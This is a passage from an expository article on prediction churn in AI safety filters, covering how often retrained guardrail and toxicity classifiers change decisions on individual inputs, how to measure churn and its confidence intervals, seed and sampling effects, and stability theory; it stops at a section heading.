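# Prediction churn in safety filters: do retrained classifiers flag the same inputs?

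## Prediction churn and how it is measured

A safety filter is a classifier that reads a prompt, a post or the output of an AI model and either flags it as harmful or passes it. Chatbot providers run these filters alongside the language model, and the system usually refuses when a filter flags something. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) calls them by their common name, "guardrails", and describes them as now standard infrastructure. Social media platforms use the same kind of classifier to find posts to remove.

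Developers retrain safety filters often, as new forms of misuse appear and labelled examples accumulate. The new version may be exactly as accurate as the old one and still decide differently on individual inputs. Prediction churn is the share of inputs on which two classifiers give different decisions. It can mean that a request accepted last week is now refused, although neither the request nor the policy has changed, or that a harmful prompt the old filter caught now gets through. *Launch and Iterate* (Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term and noted that unnecessary changes in decisions also make it harder to tell whether the new classifier is better.

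### From a score to a decision

Many filters compute a score and then turn it into a decision. The filters in *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) have a typical design, in which a transformer network processes the text, a classification layer on top of it outputs a single number, and a sigmoid function maps that number to a score between 0 and 1. The developer picks a threshold $\tau$, and the filter flags input $x$ if its score $s(x)$ is at least $\tau$ and passes it otherwise.

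Choosing a threshold means deciding how bad a false alarm is relative to a miss. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023) defines the threshold as the weight given to a false alarm divided by the combined weights of a false alarm and a miss. If a missed harm is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1+9), or 0.1. A lower threshold catches more harm but also raises the false-positive rate, the share of benign inputs that the filter flags.

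Small differences between two classifiers' scores matter mostly near the threshold. With $\tau = 0.5$, a drop from 0.98 to 0.80 leaves the decision unchanged, while a drop from 0.51 to 0.49 reverses it. If two classifiers give an input the scores $s_1$ and $s_2$, their decisions can differ only when $|s_1 - s_2| \ge |s_1 - \tau|$, meaning that the scores are at least as far apart as the first score is from the threshold. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, found this pattern in medical risk models. A patient's estimated risk could vary a good deal between retrainings without changing the treatment decision, and the reversals clustered near the threshold.

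Some quality measures, such as AUROC, don't depend on the threshold. AUROC is the probability that a random harmful input scores above a random benign one, so it depends only on the ranking. Two classifiers can have the same AUROC even if one gives systematically higher scores, and a threshold of 0.5 might then flag 1% of traffic with one and 3% with the other. Anyone who reports churn therefore has to say whether the old threshold was kept or moved to restore the old false-positive rate, because the two choices can give quite different churn figures.

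### What changes between two training runs

A training run is one complete execution of the training procedure and produces one classifier. Training involves random choices, and the seed is the number that fixes them. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (Gomez, Machado and colleagues, 2024) studied toxicity classifiers in which the seed sets the initial weights of the classification layer and the order of the training examples. In other networks, the seed also controls dropout, which switches off random units during training. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) varied initial weights, data order and dropout one at a time, training 100 models for each condition. Changing the initial weights often produced the most disagreement.

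Recording the random seed does not guarantee that a developer can rebuild the same filter from the same data, because GPU arithmetic is not exactly repeatable. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) trained a small image classifier five times under each of several conditions. On a CPU, churn was 7.96% when both the initial weights and the data order varied, 5.74% when only the data order varied, and zero when both were the same. On a GPU, two runs with the same initial weights and data order still disagreed on 3.7% of images, and their weights drifted apart within 100 training steps.

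Retraining can bring four kinds of change:

- a new seed, with the data and everything else as before;
- a new data sample, drawn from the same population as the old one;
- added examples, typically of a threat that the old filter missed;
- a new base model, meaning the pretrained language model that developers fine-tune into the filter or whose internal states the filter reads.

Real updates mix these four changes, and there are others. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues, 2024) mentions new input features and quantisation, which stores a model's weights with less numerical precision. It is still useful to distinguish the four, because only some churn is a mistake. Added examples are supposed to change decisions, but a new seed carries no information about what is harmful, so the churn it causes is noise and makes a useful baseline. If an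 update with added examples changes 3% of decisions, and two models trained on the old data with different seeds already differ on 2.5%, much of the update's churn may have nothing to do with the new examples.

### The definition, and what accuracy leaves open

Write $f_1(x)$ and $f_2(x)$ for the decisions of two classifiers on input $x$. The churn between them is the probability that they differ on a random input:

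$$C(f_1, f_2) = P\,[\,f_1(X) \neq f_2(X)\,] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\,f_1(x_i) \neq f_2(x_i)\,]$$

The sum on the right counts the disagreements on a test set of $n$ inputs and divides by $n$, without using the correct labels. A developer can therefore compute churn on as much unlabelled traffic as the computing budget allows, and send only the disagreements to human labellers. For the same reason, churn can't measure a filter's quality. Two filters that pass every input have zero churn between them. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (Prastalo and Jablonka, 2026) shows that, for chemistry models too, churn does not distinguish a model that is reliably wrong from one that is reliably right. Developers therefore need error rates as well as churn to evaluate a filter.

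Two classifiers with similar accuracy can still disagree on many inputs. Cormier and colleagues take classifier A with 90% accuracy and classifier B with 91%. Let $a$ be the share of inputs that A gets right and B gets wrong, and $b$ the share that B gets right and A gets wrong. Since B is one percentage point more accurate, $b = a + 1\%$. There are only two possible decisions, so the classifiers agree when both are wrong, and churn is $a + b = 1\% + 2a$. In the best case, B gets everything right that A did, so $a$ is zero and churn is 1%. In the worst case, all of B's errors, 9% of inputs, fall where A was right, and churn is 19%. If the two classifiers' errors were independent, churn would be 17.2%, close to the worst case.

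Churn also affects how many disagreements the developer has to label to show that B is better. At 1% churn, B is right in every disagreement, so ten are enough at the usual 5% significance level. At 19% churn, B is right in only 10 of every 19 disagreements, and the developer needs almost 1,000.

The worst case in this example is an instance of a general bound. If two classifiers disagree on an input, at least one of them must be wrong about it. So the inputs on which they disagree all lie among the errors of one or the other, and churn cannot exceed the sum of the two error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$. Bhojanapalli and colleagues state this as a lemma. There is also a floor, because classifiers with different error rates must disagree at least as often as those rates differ:

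$$|e_1 - e_2| \;\le\; C(f_1, f_2) \;\le\; e_1 + e_2$$

For two runs with equal accuracy the floor is zero, and the bounds say very little. Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained image classifiers ten times on each of five datasets, and where churn fell within the permitted range varied a lot. (The last column is simply twice the mean error rate.)

| Dataset | Mean accuracy | Churn between runs | Sum of the two error rates |
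| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.0% | 5.7% | 12.1% |
| SVHN | 87.2% | 14.3% | 25.7% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 15.2% | 48.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.3% | 26.8% | 53.5% |
| iNaturalist | 61.0% | 27.0% | 78.1% |

Churn cannot be inferred from accuracy alone in this table. SVHN and ImageNet differ by eleven points in accuracy but have nearly the same churn. ImageNet and CIFAR-100 are within three points of each other in accuracy, but churn is almost twice as high on CIFAR-100. The architectures and the number of classes also differ between rows, so the table does not establish a general relationship between accuracy and churn. Churn can also be high when accuracy is steady from run to run. On ImageNet, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.11 points, while two runs disagreed on about one image in seven.

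Papers on safety filters nevertheless use steady averages as evidence of stability. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports F1 scores for a filter called ARBITER over three seeds. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful inputs that the filter catches. On prompts, the standard deviation of F1 across seeds was between 0.10 and 1.08 points, and the paper concludes from this that ARBITER is stable. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) applies the same test to a related filter and draws a similar conclusion.

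That conclusion is right about F1, but runs with the same F1 can still flag different prompts. If two runs each catch 80 of 100 harmful prompts and wrongly flag 20 benign ones, both have an F1 of 0.8 and the spread is zero. The runs could make all the same errors or have none in common. If they have none in common, they disagree on 40 harmful and 40 benign prompts, and only 60 of the 100 prompts each run flags are flagged by both.

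### More than two runs

Churn measured between only two runs may be unusually high or low. Pairwise disagreement is churn averaged over all $M(M-1)/2$ pairs of $M$ runs, and it estimates how many decisions another retraining of the same kind would change.

There is no need to go through the pairs one by one. If $k$ of the $M$ runs flag an input, then $k(M-k)$ pairs disagree about it, so the share of disagreeing pairs for that input is

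$$PD(x) = \frac{2k(M-k)}{M(M-1)}$$

If three of ten runs flag a post, 21 of the 45 pairs of runs disagree, so $PD(x)$ is 47%. Averaging $PD(x)$ over the test set gives the pairwise disagreement. Cooper and colleagues use the complement, $1 - PD(x)$, which they call self-consistency. Values for single inputs are often more informative than the average. When Cooper and colleagues trained 101 random forests on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending, the models split almost evenly on nearly a quarter of the people in the test set.

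Arbitrariness is a stricter measure. It is the share of inputs on which at least two runs in the set disagree:

$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\,\text{some pair of runs disagrees on } x_i\,]$$

Gomez and colleagues define it this way for toxicity classifiers, where about 30% of decisions could change with the seed. Apicella and colleagues and Watson-Daniels and colleagues call the same quantity ambiguity. Other work uses "ambiguity" for a different quantity, conflicts with one fixed reference model, so readers need to check each paper's definition.

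Arbitrariness depends on how many runs there are. An added run can create a conflict where there was none, and it can never remove one. Take an input that each run flags with probability $p$, independently of the other runs. Two runs disagree about it with probability $2p(1-p)$, and $M$ runs contain at least one conflict with probability $1 - p^M - (1-p)^M$. For $p = 0.1$ this gives:

| Number of runs | Expected pairwise disagreement | Chance of at least one conflict |
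| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 18% | 18% |
| 5 | 18% | 41% |
| 10 | 18% | 65% |
| 20 | 18% | 88% |
| 40 | 18% | 98.5% |

The classifier is the same in every row of the table. An arbitrariness figure is therefore close to meaningless without the number of runs, and comparing figures from different numbers of runs is risky. Gomez and colleagues had 35 runs of one toxicity classifier and 16 of another. For the input in the table, those counts alone would give figures of 97.5% and 81.5%. *Rashomon Capacity* (2022), a paper on measuring conflicts between equally good models, notes that estimates from a subset of the possible models are underestimates unless the whole set can be characterised.

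Comparing pairwise disagreement with the share of inputs that get conflicting results across many runs shows how concentrated the instability is. Suppose pairwise disagreement is 5%. This could happen if a tenth of the inputs had a 50% chance of being flagged in any given run and the rest always got the same result. Ten runs would then conflict on nearly 10% of inputs, and further runs would add almost nothing. It could also happen if every input had a 2.6% chance of being flagged in any given run. Ten runs would then conflict on 23% of inputs, and a hundred runs on 93%. In the first case, a developer could find the unstable inputs and send them to human reviewers, but this wouldn't work in the second case because all inputs are equally unstable.

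The choice of runs also affects measured churn. A failed run that is much less accurate than the others will disagree with them, but nobody would have deployed it. Gomez and colleagues dropped runs whose error exceeded a reference model's by more than a tolerance taken from a statistical confidence interval. They kept 35 of 40 runs of the first classifier and 16 of 20 of the second. This seems the right approach as long as the report gives the rule and the number of discarded runs.

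### Why overall churn misleads for rare harms

Most traffic to a deployed filter is harmless, and this makes overall churn look reassuring whatever the filter does. Take two filters that each flag 1% of traffic, with 0.8% of traffic flagged by both. Out of a million inputs:

| | New filter flags | New filter passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old filter flags | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Old filter passes | 2,000 | 988,000 |

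The two filters disagree on 4,000 of a million inputs, so churn is 0.4%. The new filter drops 2,000 of the old filter's 10,000 flags, or a fifth, and flags 2,000 other inputs instead. Because each filter flags 1% of inputs, churn would be only 2% even if they shared no flags.

One remedy is to measure change relative to the flags. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi, 2026) uses a similar measure to compare the lists of topics that a language model extracts from the same customer comments on different occasions. It divides twice the number of shared topics by the combined length of the two lists, then subtracts the result from one. Applied to the flags from the two filters, this gives $1 - 2(0.8)/(1+1) = 0.2$, so 20% of the flags have changed. The measure needs no labels, and it would be sensible to report it alongside churn on live traffic.

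It does not separate lost catches from changed false alarms, though, and for a safety filter these have very different consequences. With labels, overall churn splits into two parts. If $\pi$ is the share of inputs that are harmful, then

$$C = \pi\, C_{\text{harmful}} + (1-\pi)\, C_{\text{benign}}$$

where each $C$ on the right is churn within one class. Let 1% of traffic be harmful, with 20% churn on harmful inputs and 0.2% on benign ones. The overall figure is again 0.4%. It would also be 0.4% if churn were 0.4% in both classes, which would be a far more stable filter where it counts.

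Some evidence suggests that predictions are less stable for the rarer class. Prastalo and Jablonka measured churn separately for each true class on chemistry datasets, where the classifier predicts a property of a molecule. On the three most imbalanced datasets, predictions for the rarer class were two to four times as unstable. In one of these, 30% of molecules belonged to the rarer class, and churn was 13.3% overall, 8.2% in the common class and 25.1% in the rare one. On balanced datasets, the two classes had comparable churn. These were small networks trained on at most a few thousand molecules, and the imbalance was mild compared with that of chatbot traffic, so the ratio may not hold for safety filters, but the result is reason to check them for the same pattern.

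Any report on a retrained filter should therefore give churn on harmful inputs and churn on benign inputs separately. The direction of each change also matters, because a negative flip, where the new filter misclassifies an input that the old one classified correctly, is worse than a corrected error.

### A sound protocol

Measuring churn starts with a test set that stays the same for every run, so that differences between test sets don't get mixed up with differences between classifiers. Miller and Blume retrained each of their models 100 times and evaluated every version on the same 10,000 cases. For a safety filter, the test set needs far more harmful inputs than a random sample of traffic would contain. If 1% of traffic is harmful, a random sample of 10,000 inputs includes about 100 harmful ones. If churn on those is 20%, the 95% margin of error from the choice of inputs alone is about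 eight points either way. *Beyond Red-Teaming* evaluates its filters on 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts, which would give the same margin. Cormier and colleagues warn that a test set becomes less useful over time, because repeated use turns up chance improvements and traffic drifts away from it. The inputs should therefore stay fixed within one comparison and change between comparisons.

The developer next does several runs for each kind of change, holding the other kinds constant. Prastalo and Jablonka used ten runs, while Cooper and colleagues typically used 101. The ARBITER paper used three seeds, which give only three pairs of runs, and each run appears in two of those pairs. The developer then computes churn separately on harmful and benign inputs for each pair and averages over the pairs.

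The interval around that average is where mistakes are easy to make. Ten runs give 45 pairs, and it is tempting to treat them as 45 independent measurements. They are nothing of the kind, because each run appears in nine pairs. If one run happens to be odd, all nine of its comparisons go up together. Huang (2026), in *When Pair Count Is Not the Sample Size*, works out the consequence for averages over all pairs. Under the usual conditions the variance is approximately

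$$\operatorname{Var} \approx \frac{4\zeta}{M}$$

where $\zeta$ measures how much the typical disagreement with other runs varies from one run to the next. The variance shrinks with the number of runs and not with the number of pairs. Going from 10 runs to 20 raises the pair count from 45 to 190, more than fourfold, but only halves the variance.

Huang also shows how badly the naive interval can fail. In a simple model with a known true value, 40 units gave 780 pairs, and the naive 95% interval contained the true value only 31% of the time. With 160 units and 12,720 pairs, it did so only 16% of the time, so more data made it worse. Intervals that allowed for the shared units contained the true value 93 to 94% of the time. When Huang replaced the pairs with the same number of independent comparisons, the naive interval contained the true value about as often as it should, so the shared units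 caused the failure.

Two standard methods repair this. The jackknife removes one complete run, recomputes the average over the remaining pairs, and repeats this for each run in turn. If $U_{(-i)}$ is the average without run $i$, and $\bar U$ is the mean of these $M$ values, the estimated variance is

$$\hat V = \frac{M-1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left(U_{(-i)} - \bar U\right)^2$$

The bootstrap instead draws $M$ runs at random with replacement, averages the disagreement over their pairs, and repeats this a few thousand times. When the same run is drawn twice, its comparison with itself has to be left out, as Bagal and colleagues do, because the disagreement is always zero and would lower the average. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) applied both methods to comparisons between language models, and the ratio of interval widths stayed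 between 0.89 and 1.02.

Published churn figures do not always follow this practice. Prastalo and Jablonka resample the 45 pairs themselves, and for one dataset they report churn of 16.1% with an interval from 15.6 to 16.7%. That interval is probably too narrow, but it is hard to say by how much without the individual runs. On a public leaderboard of coding agents, Huang found that allowing for shared entries widened the interval by a factor of 2.4 to 2.9.

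Gomez and colleagues resample the test inputs and keep their runs fixed. This is legitimate, but the resulting interval applies to those particular runs, not to retraining in general. Fixed runs are appropriate when a developer wants to know how much one particular candidate differs from the filter now in use, because the only uncertainty then comes from the sample of inputs. For a claim about retraining in general, the runs are also a sample, so the interval has to include the variation between them. For a claim about future runs on future traffic, the interval has to include both sources of uncertainty, which the bootstrap can do by resampling runs and inputs together.

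## Toxicity classifiers retrained with new random seeds

Gomez and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of how a new seed changes a safety filter. They retrained two toxicity classifiers a total of 60 times, having chosen the two that performed best out of eight that were popular on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, in January 2024. Both are versions of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, and are far smaller than the filters that chatbot providers use today.

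The larger classifier has about 355 million parameters. Gomez and colleagues fine-tuned it 40 times on 4,601 statements from ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written statements about social groups in which the toxic ones rarely contain slurs. The smaller classifier has about 124 million parameters, and they fine-tuned it 20 times on 100,000 online comments from the Jigsaw toxicity competitions.

Every run of a classifier used the same base model, examples and settings. The seed changed only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the classification layer. The rest of the network, which holds nearly all the parameters, started each run with identical weights, so a new seed changed much less than it would in a network trained from scratch.

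Gomez and colleagues kept 35 ToxiGen runs and 16 Jigsaw runs, each with a training error of at most $(1+\epsilon)$ times that of the public version of the same classifier. The tolerance $\epsilon$ was 0.016 for ToxiGen and 0.002 for Jigsaw, taken from a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval.

The rule removes only runs that are worse than the public model, so the remaining runs can still differ in accuracy. Across all 40 ToxiGen runs, test accuracy ranged from 83.4% to 86.8%. The selection has little effect on the results, since the share of texts with conflicting decisions rose by at most 1.5 percentage points on any test set when Gomez and colleagues put the five discarded ToxiGen runs back in.

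### Results by dataset

Gomez and colleagues tested the runs on held-out ToxiGen statements and on three other datasets. DynaHate contains texts that people wrote to fool a classifier, and Social Bias Frames contains mostly implicit toxicity. Gomez and colleagues merged HateXplain's separate labels for hateful and offensive posts into one toxic class. In the table, pairwise disagreement is the chance that two runs differ on a text, and arbitrariness is the share of texts on which at least two runs differ.

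| Test data | ToxiGen models: pairwise disagreement | ToxiGen models: arbitrariness | Jigsaw models: pairwise disagreement | Jigsaw models: arbitrariness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ToxiGen | 6.8% | 28.6% | 4.3% | 15.4% |
| DynaHate | 8.4% | 34.1% | 6.0% | 21.8% |
| Social Bias Frames | 8.7% | 34.4% | 7.2% | 24.4% |
| HateXplain | 8.4% | 31.9% | 8.5% | 26.6% |
| All four | 8.3% | 34.2% | 6.9% | 23.9% |

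The version Gomez and colleagues published at the FAccT conference differs in a few places. It reports 18 Jigsaw runs instead of 16, and the largest change in the table is to the arbitrariness of the Jigsaw models on HateXplain, which is 29.6% instead of 26.6%. None of the differences changes the overall findings.

Pairwise disagreement is modestly higher among the ToxiGen models (8.3%) than among the Jigsaw models (6.9%). The gap in arbitrariness is much larger, partly because there are 35 ToxiGen runs and only 16 Jigsaw runs. The two sets of runs also differ in model size and amount of training data, so it is hard to say what causes the gap in disagreement.

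Runs tended to agree more on text from the dataset they were trained on. Of the four test sets in the table, the ToxiGen models disagreed least on ToxiGen. None of the four comes from the Jigsaw data, but Gomez and colleagues also tested WikiDetox, a set of Wikipedia comments that does. All 20 Jigsaw runs together conflicted on only 4.7% of those comments. The 40 ToxiGen runs conflicted on 26.5%, slightly less than their 29.6% on ToxiGen, so the training dataset is not the only factor. The Jigsaw models may have been trained on many of the WikiDetox comments, so they would probably conflict on more than 4.7% of new text.

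The table's figure of a third probably overstates the share of a platform's posts that would get different labels from different seeds. Gomez and colleagues chose datasets that are hard for classifiers, and between 42% and 59% of the texts in the four test sets are toxic. Most posts in ordinary traffic are harmless, and different runs would probably agree on most of them.

### How 8.3% and 34.2% fit together

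Two runs disagree on an average of 8.3% of texts, while 34.2% of texts receive conflicting decisions across all 35 runs. The first figure is lower because it averages over all texts, including the 65.8% on which every run agrees. Among the contested texts alone, two runs disagree on an average of about 24% (8.3/34.2).

A pairwise disagreement of 24% across 35 runs means that roughly five runs give the typical contested text one label and the other 30 give it the opposite label. This is the 14% to 86% split that Gomez and colleagues report. The same calculation for the 16 Jigsaw runs gives a split of about 16% to 84%.

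The 14 to 86 split is only an average, though, and different patterns could produce it. A text with a single dissenting run has a pairwise disagreement of 5.7%, and a text that splits the runs 17 to 18 has 51.4%. If 59% of the contested texts had one dissenter and 41% split almost evenly, the average would again be 24%. In that case, about half the runs would flag roughly 14% of all texts, and all but one run would agree on another 20%.

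Gomez and colleagues make too strong a comparison when they liken the classifier to a judge who flips a coin in 34% of cases. With a fair coin, two runs would disagree on half of those cases, or 17% of all texts. The measured disagreement is 8.3%, about half that, so on average the runs lean heavily toward one label on those texts. The 8.3% is the relevant number for a platform that replaces one run with another.

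### Targeted groups

Gomez and colleagues also pooled the four datasets and broke the results down by the group each text targets. For both classifiers, texts about LGBTQ people had more conflicting decisions than misogynist or misandrist texts.

The size of the differences is less clear. In its discussion of discrimination, the paper gives 38% arbitrariness for texts about race and 20% for misogynist or misandrist texts, without specifying the classifier. In the results section, the ToxiGen models have 35% arbitrariness for anti-LGBTQ texts and around 30% for misogynist or misandrist ones. For the Jigsaw models, arbitrariness is more than twice as high for racist texts as for misogynist or misandrist ones. The 20% therefore doesn't match the ToxiGen figure, and 38% is slightly less than twice 20%, so the two figures don't quite fit the Jigsaw result either. The bar chart of these results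 has no values printed on the bars, so the percentages are best treated as approximate.

The cause is also unclear. The chart pools four datasets, so one group's texts may come more often from a dataset on which the runs disagree a lot. ToxiGen has about the same number of examples for each group, and Gomez and colleagues suggest that balanced training data may spread the conflicts more evenly. That would fit the smaller gaps among the ToxiGen models, but with only two classifiers it is a plausible guess.

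### Texts that human annotators agreed on

Seed effects would be easier to accept if the runs disagreed only on texts that people also disagree about. To check this, Gomez and colleagues used datasets with several human labels per text and called a text ambiguous if at least one annotator differed from the rest. The runs disagreed more on ambiguous texts, even though the classifiers had been trained only on the majority label, which doesn't show how divided the annotators were. But the runs also disagreed considerably on texts with unanimous labels.

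The strength of this finding depends on how many people annotated each text. ToxiGen and HateXplain have three annotators per text. If one person in five would dissent from the majority view of a text, three random annotators would still all agree with probability $0.8^3 + 0.2^3$, or 52%, so many texts with unanimous labels may be less obvious than they look. Measuring Hate Speech, another dataset in the comparison, includes texts with only one annotator, where disagreement is impossible. WikiDetox is a better test because it has at least eight annotators per comment. The same pattern held there, though conflicts were rare among the Jigsaw models. It seems safe to conclude that some of the disagreement between models falls on clear cases, but the share is uncertain.

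### Whether a seed-dependent removal is arbitrary

Gomez and colleagues argue that removing a post because of a random seed violates human rights principles, regardless of how often it happens. They rely on the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty with 173 parties. It allows restrictions on expression only when they are provided by law and necessary, and it requires impartial tribunals and equal protection. They take this to mean that moderation must follow rules. If a classifier trained with seed 1 removes a news report and one trained with seed 42 leaves it up, the difference doesn't come from a rule, because the report and the policy are the same in both cases.

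Gomez and colleagues add that the author of the post has no way to contest this. Nobody can tell that a decision depended on the seed without other training runs. They consider the procedure unfair even when the removal is correct. They concede that the covenant binds states and reaches companies only indirectly, for example through the European Union's Digital Services Act. They also want companies to publish arbitrariness figures alongside the accuracy figures that such laws already require.

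One can reply that any fixed rule must decide borderline cases somewhat arbitrarily. A speed limit of 50 could just as well have been 52, but a driver caught at 51 has no complaint if the limit applies to everyone. A deployed classifier is also a fixed rule, because the developer draws the seed once and identical posts then get the same decision, whoever wrote them. Human moderation also involves chance, since the decision in a close case can depend on which moderator sees it.

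This reply works fairly well for one classifier and truly borderline posts, but less well for a classifier that the developer keeps retraining. Drivers can read the speed limit in advance, and it changes only when somebody decides to change it, whereas users of a platform can't see where the classifier draws the line, and a new seed moves it without anyone deciding to. The reply also doesn't help with texts that are clear to human readers. So the case against seed-dependent removal is strongest where retraining is frequent and runs disagree about posts that people find easy to judge.

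### Current guard models

Since these experiments, many chatbot filters have become language models with billions of parameters that write out a verdict, sometimes after reasoning. No study published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have retrained such a filter with new seeds and reported how many individual inputs get a different verdict. The nearest evidence is about refusals by small chat models. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found that models' non-refusal rates on individual prompts had a correlation of 0.984 after a new post-training seed and 0.811 after a new pretraining seed.

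Papers on guard models sometimes train with several seeds, but they report averages. For example, *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* trains each version of its filter, LR-Guard, with three seeds. LR-Guard adds small trainable components to a frozen Llama model with eight billion parameters. On prompts, the standard deviation of its F1 across seeds was between 0.15 and 1.05 points.

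Runs with equal F1 can still flag different prompts, and the version of LR-Guard trained on the WildGuardMix dataset shows how much this leaves open. With one seed, it missed 13.4% of the harmful prompts in the WildGuardMix test set and flagged 6.1% of the benign ones. For a second run with exactly the same two error rates, the number of changed decisions could be anything from zero to the figures in the last row:

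| Errors of the two runs | Changed decisions per 1,000 harmful prompts | Changed decisions per 1,000 benign prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All the same | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | 232 | 114 |
| None in common | 268 | 122 |

The spread of F1 would be zero in all three cases. Reporting churn would also take little work, because a developer who has trained three guards and run them on a test set already has their decisions and only needs to compare them prompt by prompt.

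### Sampling randomness and training randomness

Guards that write their verdicts as text add another source of disagreement. The RoBERTa classifiers compute one score per text, so each trained classifier should return the same decision every time, apart from rounding differences. A language model produces a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software often uses those probabilities to pick one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most likely token, but at higher temperatures an unchanged guard can flag a prompt now and pass it a minute later. Here, "seed" can refer to either the random choices in training or those in sampling.

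*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured sampling randomness in four chat models without retraining any of them. Each model answered 876 harmful prompts under 20 settings, which combined four temperatures with five sampling seeds. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labeled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. The table gives the share of prompts whose answers received more than one label.

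| Model | Temperature 0, five seeds | Temperature 1, five seeds | All 20 settings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

Like arbitrariness, these flip rates count any conflict within a set of answers. They therefore grow with the number of answers, so the last column isn't comparable with the other two. They also depend on the three labels. When Larsen merged partial help with refusal, the average flip rate over all settings fell from 24.9% to 11.4%.

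Some labels changed even at temperature zero, where the sampling seed should have no effect. Larsen found that the answers varied, probably because of GPU arithmetic. Llama gave exactly the same text five times for 73.4% of prompts, but Qwen 2.5 did so for only 17.6%. The judge also added noise, giving mixed labels for nine of the 154 prompts on which Qwen 2.5's five answers were identical.

This shows that a comparison between two retrained guards could include a good deal of disagreement unrelated to training. However, the filter did not change in any of these cases, and chat models' refusals may be more or less stable than a guard's verdicts.

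Randomness from training seeds and from sampling can act together. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two chat models on harmless instructions with five training seeds each, then gave them 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with one billion parameters complied with 73% of the requests under one seed and 82% under another, so the two versions must have responded differently to at least 40 requests. Fraser and colleagues attribute any such variation at temperature zero to the training seed, but at 0.7 sampling adds to it. They report only total scores, so the two versions could have differed on many more than 40 requests.

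A developer can separate the two sources by running each guard on the same inputs twice. Suppose that, because of sampling, one training run flags an input with probability $p$ and another with probability $q$. The chance that their decisions differ is

$$p(1-q) + q(1-p) = \big[\,p(1-p) + q(1-q)\,\big] + (p-q)^2$$

The term in square brackets is how often a run disagrees with itself when it classifies the same input twice, averaged over the two runs. The term $(p-q)^2$ is the additional disagreement from changing the training run. If both runs flag an input 60% of the time, they disagree 48% of the time, all of it due to sampling. If one flags it 90% of the time and the other 30%, they disagree 66% of the time, with 30 points due to sampling and 36 due to training. Subtracting the average self-disagreement from the disagreement between runs, both averaged over a test set, gives the part due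 to training. Where the software allows it, a simpler option is to avoid sampling by reading the probability of the "unsafe" verdict and comparing it with a threshold.

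## Uniform stability and its link to generalisation

A new seed changes decisions even when the data stay the same, but most retraining also changes the data. Since the 1970s, learning theorists have studied how much a change in the training set can change the resulting classifier. The central work is *Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002). Bousquet and Elisseeff wanted to explain why a classifier that does well on its training examples also does well on new ones. They were not studying churn, but their definitions lead to a bound on it when only a few training examples change.

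The theory covers deterministic algorithms whose result does not depend on the order of the examples, so it does not account for random seeds. *Stability of Randomized Learning Algorithms* (Elisseeff, Evgeniou and Pontil, 2005) extended the definitions to algorithms that make random choices.

### Definitions of stability

Let the training set $S$ contain $n$ examples drawn independently from one population, each an input with its correct label. The algorithm $A$ turns $S$ into a classifier $A_S$. The loss $\ell(A_S, z)$ measures how badly that classifier does on an example $z$. The simplest choice is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. The set $S^{\setminus i}$ is $S$ without its $i$-th example.

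An algorithm has hypothesis stability $\beta$ if deleting any one example changes the loss by at most $\beta$ on average, over random training sets and random new inputs:

$$E_{S,z}\,\big|\ell(A_S, z) - \ell(A_{S^{\setminus i}}, z)\big| \le \beta \quad \text{for every } i$$

Uniform stability replaces the average with the worst case. The loss may change by at most $\beta$ whatever the training set, whichever example the developer deletes and whatever the input:

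$$\sup_z \big|\ell(A_S, z) - \ell(A_{S^{\setminus i}}, z)\big| \le \beta \quad \text{for every } S \text{ and } i$$

Both definitions concern deleting an example. Replacing an example amounts to deleting it and adding a new one, so under uniform stability a replacement changes the loss by at most $2\beta$.

For a filter with two possible decisions, hypothesis stability under the 0-1 loss bounds churn. The loss on an input changes exactly when the decision does, so the average absolute change in loss is the expected churn from deleting one example. Bousquet and Elisseeff also discuss a weaker condition called error stability, which compares only the average losses of the classifiers trained with and without that example. An algorithm can meet this condition perfectly while its decisions change on many inputs, as long as the error rate stays the same.

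Uniform stability is the strongest of these conditions, and this has drawbacks. Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári (2019) point out in *An Exponential Efron-Stein Inequality for $L_q$ Stable Learning Rules* that it does not depend on which inputs are common, and that nobody can estimate it from a finite sample. A developer can estimate hypothesis stability from a finite sample because it is an average.

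### The bound and its proof

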